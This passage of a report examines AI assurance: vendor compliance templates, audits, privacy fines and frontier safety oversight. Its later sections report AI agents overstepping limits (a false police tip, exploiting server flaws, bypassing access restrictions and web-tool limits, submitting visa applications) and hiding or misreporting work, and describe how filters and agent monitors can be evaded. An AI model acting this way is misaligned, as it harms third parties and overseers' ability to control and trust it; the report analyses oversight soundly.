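A well-known case shows why it matters who tests a model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are usually measured by the chance that they give a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.50. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and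 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 on the university hospital's patients. At the recommended setting, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic has since revised the model, and other hospitals could have got better or worse results. Hospitals have reason to test locally because a supplier's average doesn't show how the model will perform on their own wards.

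Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own patients' data. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. They found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79 per cent of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test.

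The survey is better evidence than the interviews because it covers hospitals across the country and concerns a specific action. A majority had checked accuracy for themselves, which doesn't fully support the idea that customers simply accept what a vendor gives them. But most users reported no local test for bias. The pattern by wealth also matters for the small lender with no data scientists, which is probably in the same position as a hospital with thin margins. The hospitals reported on themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough study to an afternoon's check. The answers are from 2023, and practice may have changed since.

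Two surveys from August 2026 give newer figures, though on slightly different questions. One, published jointly by CCM and KLAS Research, a company that rates health software, found that 93 per cent of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). At least 43 per cent therefore use AI without one, though they may still test models in other ways, such as on a copy of old records.

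The other survey, by Redesign Health, which builds healthcare start-ups, asked 112 health system executives about buying AI. It found that 71 per cent followed an "Epic-first" strategy, which presumably means they look at what Epic offers before considering other vendors (Pennic, 2026, *Redesign Health Study*). Redesign Health has an interest in the answer, because its start-ups have to compete with Epic or sell alongside it. Even so, the result fits the reasons a bank has for choosing its cloud vendor's tools, such as avoiding the work of bringing in a new supplier. The result doesn't show who tests the models after the purchase, and a hospital could buy everything from Epic and still test each model carefully.

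### Why less is known about filters and templates

The use of open-source toolkits is much better documented than the use of cloud compliance templates. Researchers can download Fairlearn for free, study how volunteers use it and publish the results. Compliance templates are inside customers' paid accounts, alongside records of unmet requirements that few compliance officers would want to show to outside researchers.

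Timing is another reason. Microsoft announced its AI templates in November 2024, and the review's search ended nine months later. Academic studies often take longer than that to recruit participants and pass peer review. Content filters are a little older, but Deng and colleagues describe generative AI as "substantially under-studied" in this literature. They also note that most research has focused on engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers. Compliance officers and procurement staff, who would choose and complete a template, have received much less attention.

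The evidence on Fairlearn can't fill this gap, because companies adopt templates and content filters differently. A data scientist usually chooses an open-source library herself and can ignore it next time, but a compliance department can require every team to complete a template. Templates could therefore spread faster than the libraries did, with less enthusiasm from the people who use them. Azure customers get content filters without choosing them, so a survey that asked whether a firm "uses" a content filter wouldn't distinguish a bank that had tested three thresholds from one that didn't know it had a filter.

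The British government counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance goods or services in the UK in 2024, including 84 specialists, according to RAi UK. The same government assessment found that demand was weak because potential customers didn't understand the risks, the rules or the value of assurance. The number of sellers therefore doesn't show how widely companies use assurance. When there are many sellers and buyers are hesitant, a vendor has an advantage if it can add a template to a contract the customer has already signed.

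The closest evidence on how people use templates comes from practitioners' experience with checklists. In a 2024 study in the review, data scientists and product managers rewrote items on a fairness checklist to suit their products and built them into their routines. Templates should work this way, and vendors let customers edit theirs. But industry partners told Hollanek and colleagues that compliance experts often write checklists in technical language that other departments can't interpret, and that the lists are long and tedious. As a result, they said, teams skip or underestimate important decisions during design.

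The two accounts differ mainly in who adapted the list. Hollanek and colleagues chose product managers as the main users of their own AI Act toolkit because product managers work with every department. The toolkit lets them assign each task to the person best placed to do it. It also produces a PDF record for people inside and outside the company, much like a vendor's product.

Adoption rates alone would not show whether templates have become sufficient in practice. Researchers could also ask compliance officers how often they had added a control that the vendor left out, or marked as failed a control that the software had passed. If the bank's officer had done neither in two years, the vendor's list would in effect be the bank's standard, regardless of its policy.

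## What auditors and regulators accept as proof

Even if a bank's compliance officer never questions the vendor's list, the bank may still have to satisfy someone outside it. Certifiers, accountants and the bias auditors that New York City requires each check the evidence against different criteria, and none of them has to use a cloud vendor's template.

### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines how the bank runs its AI work but does not judge the loan model. The certifier first reads the bank's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

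Auditors assess the bank against the standard and the bank's own commitments. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and an AI system's effects on people. The bank decides which controls it needs to address its risks and records its reasons in a statement of applicability. It has to compare its choice with the annex, but it may also design controls or take them from another source, so a vendor's template can become part of a certified system.

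One control in the annex requires the bank to document how it tests a model and by what criteria. Suppose the bank has chosen a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 because a data scientist found that figure in a tutorial. The certifier can easily check that the bank applied the test before each release and that a manager signed the result. A good certifier would also ask why the bank thought 0.8 suited lending, but the standard gives no figure that the certifier could require instead.

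Whether the certifier asks depends partly on how much the audit team knows about AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. The standard should make it harder for a firm that knows only information security to certify a lender's AI work, but it adds no test that a model has to pass.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some of their own AI services. A bank that uses those services can treat the certificates as some evidence about its supplier, but they don't cover the bank's decisions about whom to lend to.

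### SOC 2 reports

If the bank buys its chatbot from a start-up, it will probably ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures.

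The supplier writes its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they meet the AICPA's criteria. The start-up could therefore copy its controls from Amazon's framework, but the accountant would still judge them against the AICPA's criteria. Fairness isn't one of the five categories those criteria cover, so a supplier could get a clean report even if its chatbot gives worse answers to customers who write in Polish.

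Accountants can also give opinions on other subjects against other criteria, and a client might propose a vendor's template as the criteria. Under the AICPA's standards, the accountant must first decide that the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Templates tend to be objective and measurable, but one that covers only technical settings, as AWS's replacement templates do, is harder to call complete. An accountant could reasonably accept such a template for an opinion on security settings, but would find it hard to defend for an opinion on responsible AI as a whole.

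### Checking a report from the client's software

An auditor who rejects the vendor's criterion may still use the vendor's evidence. The AICPA's standards require an accountant who uses information produced by the client to evaluate whether it is reliable enough, including whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough.

Suppose the bank says that a loan officer reviewed every refusal in June, and its compliance software produces a report of 1,200 reviews. A careful auditor might:

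1. watch an employee run the report, and check which dates and filters the employee used;
2. compare the total with the lending system, which might show 1,260 refusals;
3. trace a sample of the entries back to the case files;
4. find out who can edit the entries;
5. decide whether the report has enough detail to support the bank's statement.

Comparing the totals would show 60 refusals with no recorded review. The last step is harder because a logged click doesn't prove real oversight.

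The comparison works only if the two systems record events separately. If the compliance software and the lending system both took their totals from the same faulty log, the totals would match but be wrong. An auditor checking Amazon's evidence on custom models could use the bank's cloud bill, which should include the models in Frankfurt that Audit Manager can't list.

A SOC 2 report on the cloud platform can save the auditor some of this work. The auditor still has to check that the report covers the compliance software as well as the servers, and that the bank has done what the report lists as customers' responsibility, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave.

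### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers in New York City from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. If the bank recruited in New York, the law would cover its hiring but not its lending.

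Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool selects people, this is the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that the law sets no threshold for these ratios. An employer with a ratio of 0.40 might face a discrimination claim under other laws, but it complies with Local Law 144 as fully as one with 0.95.

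The law is stricter about who can do the audit. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in an organisation that does, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains. The rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

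The prescribed arithmetic is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to do this. Although their firm sells the test, they also found problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men, the published audit will still show perfect equality. Gerchick and colleagues complain that the metrics can fail to represent how employers use the tools, and this is one way that can happen.

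Missing data can hide a disparity too. For example, a tool might select 200 of 400 men and 170 of 400 women, while another 200 applicants didn't state their sex.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex stated | 200 of 400 (50%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| If half of the others were women | 250 of 500 (50%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 0.72 |

The second row assumes that the tool selected 50 of the 100 extra men and 10 of the 100 extra women. The audit doesn't show whether that happened. After allowing for this kind of missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below four-fifths.

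They searched for audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. They knew of no public register, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the address of the old one, which erased it. (Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code.)

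The small number doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may conclude that it needs no audit.

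An earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. Most of the tools may have treated groups similarly, but employers with worse figures may also have dropped the tool or kept the audit private, and outsiders cannot count those cases.

New York City rarely investigated beyond the published audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology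 office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

For two years, a published report usually satisfied the regulator, even when it had visible defects. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. DLA Piper now advises employers not to assume that a vendor-supplied audit complies with the law.

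### One control, two sets of audit procedures

Cloud systems are also difficult to audit because the provider and the customer each control part of the system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI systems that run in the cloud. In June 2026 it released separate procedures for each party's auditor, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). The association isn't independent of the vendors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the partners in its AI safety initiative.

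Control AIS-02 requires a security baseline for applications. The provider's auditor checks that the provider has defined a baseline and examines how it arrived at the one for its AI services. The bank's auditor then assesses whether the bank's baseline "aligns with the provider's recommended secure configuration". The provider's recommendation is the criterion for this step, so the bank could pass by matching a weak setting if the provider recommended one.

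The bank can't rely on the provider for all of AIS-02, though. Its auditor also has to check that the bank has classified its applications by risk, limits who has access, and reviews its practices against laws and standards such as the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. For a security control like AIS-02, the provider's advice is often the best available, because Microsoft knows more than the bank about securing Azure. But Microsoft has no comparable advantage in deciding which borrowers the bank should accept.

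The bank can rely less on its provider under the procedures for AIS-10, which covers the validation of outputs. The provider's auditor checks for regular red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the tests should cover harmful and biased output. The bank must also do its own red teaming, suited to its own applications, and show that it acted on the results, so a log from the provider's content filter wouldn't be enough. The procedures for cloud customers mention insecure and adversarial output but not bias, so the bank could pass AIS-10 without testing whether its chatbot treats the bank's customers equally.

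A separate control, A&A-02, sets the general rule that the customer must have its own independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor should confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on the provider's audits, and the assessment should also cover how the customer has configured its AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that customers depend on the provider's compliance tools, and it tells the provider's auditor to review the automated controls in them. A bank could use that review as evidence that the software works, but it would still need someone to check what its own staff had done with it.

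### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, such as the bank's agent that changes customers' repayment dates. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. The company announced $15 million of funding in July 2025, in a round led by the investor Nat Friedman's fund. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic.

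The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor examines the company's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or takes actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter, which suits products that change too often for an annual audit to keep up.

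These tests make an AIUC-1 certificate more rigorous evidence than a screenshot of a filter's settings. But the company that writes the standard benefits when more firms seek certificates, and a standard that most applicants fail would be hard to sell. Insurance claims could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others. Until there are enough claims to compare, buyers have to judge the standard by its contents and the people behind it.

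AIUC-1 weakens the claim that cloud vendors define compliance, because no cloud vendor owns the standard. But it does little for the bank's loan model, which isn't an agent, and it is still a private company's opinion of what good behaviour is.

### What auditors have to work with

Auditors might resist a vendor's criterion more easily if they had good methods of their own, but *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many lacked them at the time. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations in 27 sessions and catalogued 390 tools for AI audits. They finished collecting tools in September 2023, before the cloud vendors released most of their AI templates.

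Nearly half of the tools helped auditors find or manage standards, through statements of principle, checklists and documentation. Roughly 120, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, measured performance. Only about 45 helped people discover harms, about 13 gave auditors structured access to a company's models or data, and two helped auditors communicate results. A bank's auditor would have had many tools for calculating an approval gap, but far fewer for finding out which applicants it had harmed.

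Despite the many standards, it was still unclear which one to use. One interviewee from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others wanted regulators to define good practice. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62 per cent used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Auditors can therefore use a vendor's formulas without adopting its criterion, at least while each of them builds a different audit around those formulas.

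Limited access was another common problem. Interviewees said that companies often withheld or only partly disclosed details such as how they sampled data and which version of a model they tested. One complained that the auditors who get access are usually those willing to say nice things about the technology. Some journalists preferred to study a system's outputs from outside, because a company that provides access also controls what the auditor sees. Most interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, so the complaints may be less typical elsewhere.

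Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to fill part of the gap with a complete process for outside assessors. They distinguish an audit, which usually looks for failures in a finished system, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it along the way. The process has four parts:

- a matrix that sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life;
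- interview questions for each group, from leaders and developers to users and people the system affects;
- a rubric that compares the work and its results with good practice;
- a template for the final report, with recommendations.

For the loan model, an assessor would question loan officers and borrowers as well as data scientists, and might find that officers approve the model's refusals without reading them.

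Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that allocates housing assistance for a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the process is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they applied it themselves, so it is uncertain how well a busy audit firm would do with the same materials. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

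### Fines for companies that had compliance vendors

Regulators enforcing California's privacy law have penalised companies even though they had bought software to handle people's privacy choices. This is the best evidence against the strong claim that regulators treat a vendor's checks as the test of compliance.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) describes Honda's case. California's privacy law lets people opt out of having a company sell or share their personal information, including for advertising that follows them between websites. Honda's American subsidiary hired OneTrust, a compliance vendor, to supply the tool that let visitors to its websites refuse advertising cookies.

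The cookies were on by default. To refuse them, a visitor had to click a switch and then a button labelled "Confirm My Choices". A visitor who later changed her mind could accept them all again with one click on "Allow All". California's regulations require symmetry, which means the more private choice can't take more steps than the less private one. The agency found that the tool failed because refusing took two clicks and accepting again took one.

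Honda had to add a "Reject All" button and consult a designer who would test its privacy request methods on users. The duty was Honda's whether or not it had good reason to trust OneTrust, and regardless of which company had chosen the layout. The order names OneTrust but doesn't discuss either question.

Honda settled without admitting a violation and agreed to a fine of $632,500, most of it for conduct other than its use of the cookie tool. Its web form required people to give at least eight pieces of information to opt out, although Honda generally needed only two to find them in its database. Honda also made some people confirm that they had authorised someone else to opt out for them. The agency attributed $382,500 to these practices, or $2,500 for each of the 153 cases it counted. The remaining $250,000 covered both the cookie tool and Honda's failure to produce contracts with advertising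 companies, and the order doesn't divide it further.

The clothing retailer Todd Snyder is a clearer example of misplaced trust. Its opt-out tool didn't work properly, and the agency fined it $345,178. The agency alleged that the company had deferred to outside privacy tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation", according to Inside Privacy's *Clothing Retailer Todd Snyder, Inc. Settles CPPA Allegations*. The National Law Review reported that the agency also said the company would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website.

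The health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million to settle with California's Attorney General. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com* describes allegations that Healthline kept sending identifying data to advertisers after readers had opted out, and never tested whether one of its opt-out methods worked. Healthline replied that its compliance vendor might not have blocked every tracker. In February 2026 the agency fined PlayOn Sports $1.1 million, partly because the company had sent people to the advertising industry's own opt-out tools, which didn't satisfy the law (Holland & Knight, 2026).

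Wide use of these tools didn't make them sufficient. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Sought Help From Privacy Vendors. They Still Got Fined* (2025) reports that OneTrust claimed more than 14,000 customers, including 75 of the 100 largest American companies. A lawyer told the publication that vendors' default settings often don't meet the requirements of American privacy law. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* ranks opt-out tools that don't work as the most common violation, and describes ready-made links and forms that looked compliant but weren't connected to the trackers. Waldman's theory that vendors' readings of privacy law can become the law therefore has an important exception when a regulator tests the product.

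Some regulators may be easier for a bank to satisfy than California's. California's rule about clicks is precise and anyone with a web browser can check it, but a bank's website doesn't show whether its loan model refuses qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. Published fines also give a one-sided picture, because a regulator that accepts a vendor's report and closes the file may never announce a decision.

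The AI Act will let European authorities go further than the New York department did when it read published audits. They can demand the documentation and data behind a high-risk system, and in some circumstances its source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for a technical test if the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law. For the loan model, the main authority will normally be the financial supervisor. If its staff can recalculate the bank's error rates from the original data, the vendor's scorecard will be only a starting point. Otherwise, the supervisor will probably have to rely on the scorecard or pay someone else to check it.

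## What the toolkits mean for oversight of frontier risk

A financial supervisor could use the bank's data to work out whether its loan model treats applicants unequally, but not whether the language model behind its chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. That is a frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The model's developer, which may be a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI or the cloud vendor itself, is mainly responsible for preventing it.

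Developers use frontier safety frameworks to explain how they manage these risks. A framework typically sets out which capabilities worry the company, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each publish a framework and sell a toolkit, but the frameworks have little in common with the toolkits.

### What each one checks

| Risk | What a cloud toolkit checks | What a developer's framework and tests look at |
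|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Whether a message or answer falls into a category such as violence, misconduct or dangerous content | Whether the model gives someone real help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon |
| Cyberattack | Whether someone is trying to trick the model, and whether the customer's own systems are secure | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's systems |
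| Deception | Whether an answer agrees with its source documents | Whether the model hides what it did or misreports results |
| Unsanctioned action by an agent | Whether an action fits the task and the customer's rules | Whether the model gets out of its test environment or works around restrictions |

A filter checks whether a message about weapons looks dangerous, but a developer needs to know how much further a person could get with the model than without it. Someone could split a dangerous question into twenty ordinary chemistry questions, and a filter that scores each message separately might pass them all. Filters are still useful for frontier safety, and developers run their own for this purpose. But an auditor can't judge how well the developer's filter works from the bank's hate and violence settings.

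In the cyber row, the toolkit and the developer assess different risks. A compliance template covers whether the bank has protected its AI system from attackers, while the system card published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lists tests of the model as an attacker, including against websites, cryptography and networks.

The toolkit has almost nothing for detecting deception. A groundedness check compares an answer with documents, so it doesn't show whether the model reported its own work honestly. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog include agents that altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results.

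Toolkits also miss risks that arise before customers get access to a model. Customers use a toolkit when they build something on a finished model, but the developer's staff may have used that model for months by then, and no customer's dashboard would cover that period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can arise even if a company never deploys a model externally.

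### Checks on agents' actions

The toolkits come closest to frontier safety in their newer checks on agents. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a program, open a web page or change a record. Checking each call before it runs can prevent harm that a filter on the agent's text would miss.

Microsoft's Task Adherence check compares an agent's tool calls with what the user asked for and flags those that don't fit. If a customer asks the bank's agent for her balance and the agent tries to change her repayment date, the check should catch it. Amazon's AgentCore Policy blocks tool calls that break rules the cloud customer has written, such as "no refund above €500 without approval". Google's Model Armor can screen traffic between agents and their tools, mainly for hidden instructions and leaks of sensitive data. Microsoft's August 2026 design adds checkpoints where a person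 must approve an action.

Anthropic built something similar for its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The cloud products follow much the same sequence, though a bank's rules would check for an unauthorised refund rather than an escape.

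These checks work best when each tool does one narrow thing. A call named "change repayment date" is easy to judge. But if the agent can write and run its own programs, one call might contain 300 lines of code, and a rule whose only input is "run program" has very little information about what that code does. The bank can avoid much of this problem by giving its agent five narrow tools, but a developer that wants to know what a model can do has to test it with broad ones.

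### Would a toolkit have caught Claude's false murder tip?

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

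Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with three other kinds of action by Claude: exploiting basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. In one case, a scientific analysis needed a tool on a university's server. Claude extracted the tool's code and used a flaw to run its calculation there. Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved.

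The table shows what would probably have happened if Claude had been running behind a cloud toolkit. Its entries are inferences from how the products work, since the incident didn't involve them.

| What Claude did | Content filter | Check that the action fits the task | Rule written by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the false tip | Probably passes it, because the text is polite | Could pass it, because the task was to try things on web pages | Blocks it if a rule covers forms |
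| Ran commands on a server through a flaw | Probably passes it | Might flag it | Blocks it if the server isn't on an approved list |
| Reached restricted data with a token it found | Probably passes it | Might pass it, because the data served the task | Blocks it if the server isn't on an approved list |
| Shortened links to avoid a limit | Passes it | Probably passes it | Blocks it if a rule covers link shorteners |

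The actions in the middle column are the most worrying. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. A check for agents that stray from their task may not detect this behavior, because the agent is still pursuing its task.

Written rules seem better, but someone has to think of them in advance. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A customer who copied that list into a cloud product would have had the same gap. The model may also have operated the form by clicking and typing, and enforcing a rule about forms would then require software that could recognise a form submission from those actions.

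An approved list of websites would have stopped most of this, but it would also have stopped several tests that needed the open web. Requiring human approval would slow testing down. If Anthropic ran a task 1,000 times with 20 actions needing approval in each run, a reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each action would need 83 hours. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. A bank's agent that needs only four internal systems is much easier to confine, so the cloud products may suit the bank well even though they would not have suited the test that went wrong.

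A log would have recorded all four kinds of action. Anthropic found most of the cases by going back through transcripts.

### What binds frontier developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts in consultation with companies and others, explains how to comply. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must send their safety and security frameworks to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators assess their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft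 have signed the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The false tip probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition of loss of control requires death or injury.

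New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

None of these laws treats a cloud toolkit as evidence of frontier safety. But they share a weakness with the vendors' templates: the company writes much of the document that the authorities then hold it to. Under SB 53, a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising little. The EU's code limits this problem by specifying what a framework must contain and by giving the AI Office a copy that it can question.

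### Who writes the White House Accord's standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
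2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to dates, according to the White House's statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The board committees should aim to meet by then too. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*,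 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests a document inside each company, and the Accord commits the signatories to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The published commitments don't assign the drafting to NIST or any other public body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also drafted the Accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

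Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. This could work well if the auditor uses January to insist on demanding standards. But the auditor could also help write the criteria it then applies, or sign a contract before anyone knows what the work involves.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on the Accord, but they didn't sign it. Google is the only one of the three big toolkit vendors with even a moral obligation to follow it. The Accord's standards are unlikely to have come from a cloud toolkit, since the other two vendors aren't part of it.

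Government pressure can still change what the companies do. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the administration's AI task force first acted after an Anthropic incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model in testing submitted visa applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

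### How much the frameworks commit companies to

An auditor who checks a company against its own framework may have little to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

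Much of the problem was vague language. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework sets no limit, an auditor can verify that the company considered a pause but not whether it should have paused. The bank's auditor has the same difficulty with "appropriate measures" against bias, except that here the regulated company chose the words.

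The frameworks also contained little on loss of control, the risk that Claude's unintended actions illustrate in a mild form. Companies typically described research they hoped to do and committed to few safeguards. The right-hand column of the coverage table above therefore shows what developers look at, and an auditor shouldn't read it as a list of firm promises.

Oversight was also weak, with seven of the 12 companies scoring zero on internal audit. Anthropic's framework provided for outside review, but Stelling and colleagues found that it limited the review to whether the company had followed its own procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run a weapons test on time without judging whether the test was any good. Anthropic has since replaced that framework. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it planned to show some external reviewers the passages it had removed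 from the public version and ask whether the removals were appropriate. This gives outsiders more to read, but commenting on redactions is much narrower than auditing the company.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring scheme follows an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so other experts might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the low scores.

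### Auditors who set their own criteria

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have far more freedom than a procedural review allows. They propose that frontier AI auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". They would interview staff and see confidential material such as a model's internals and training records.

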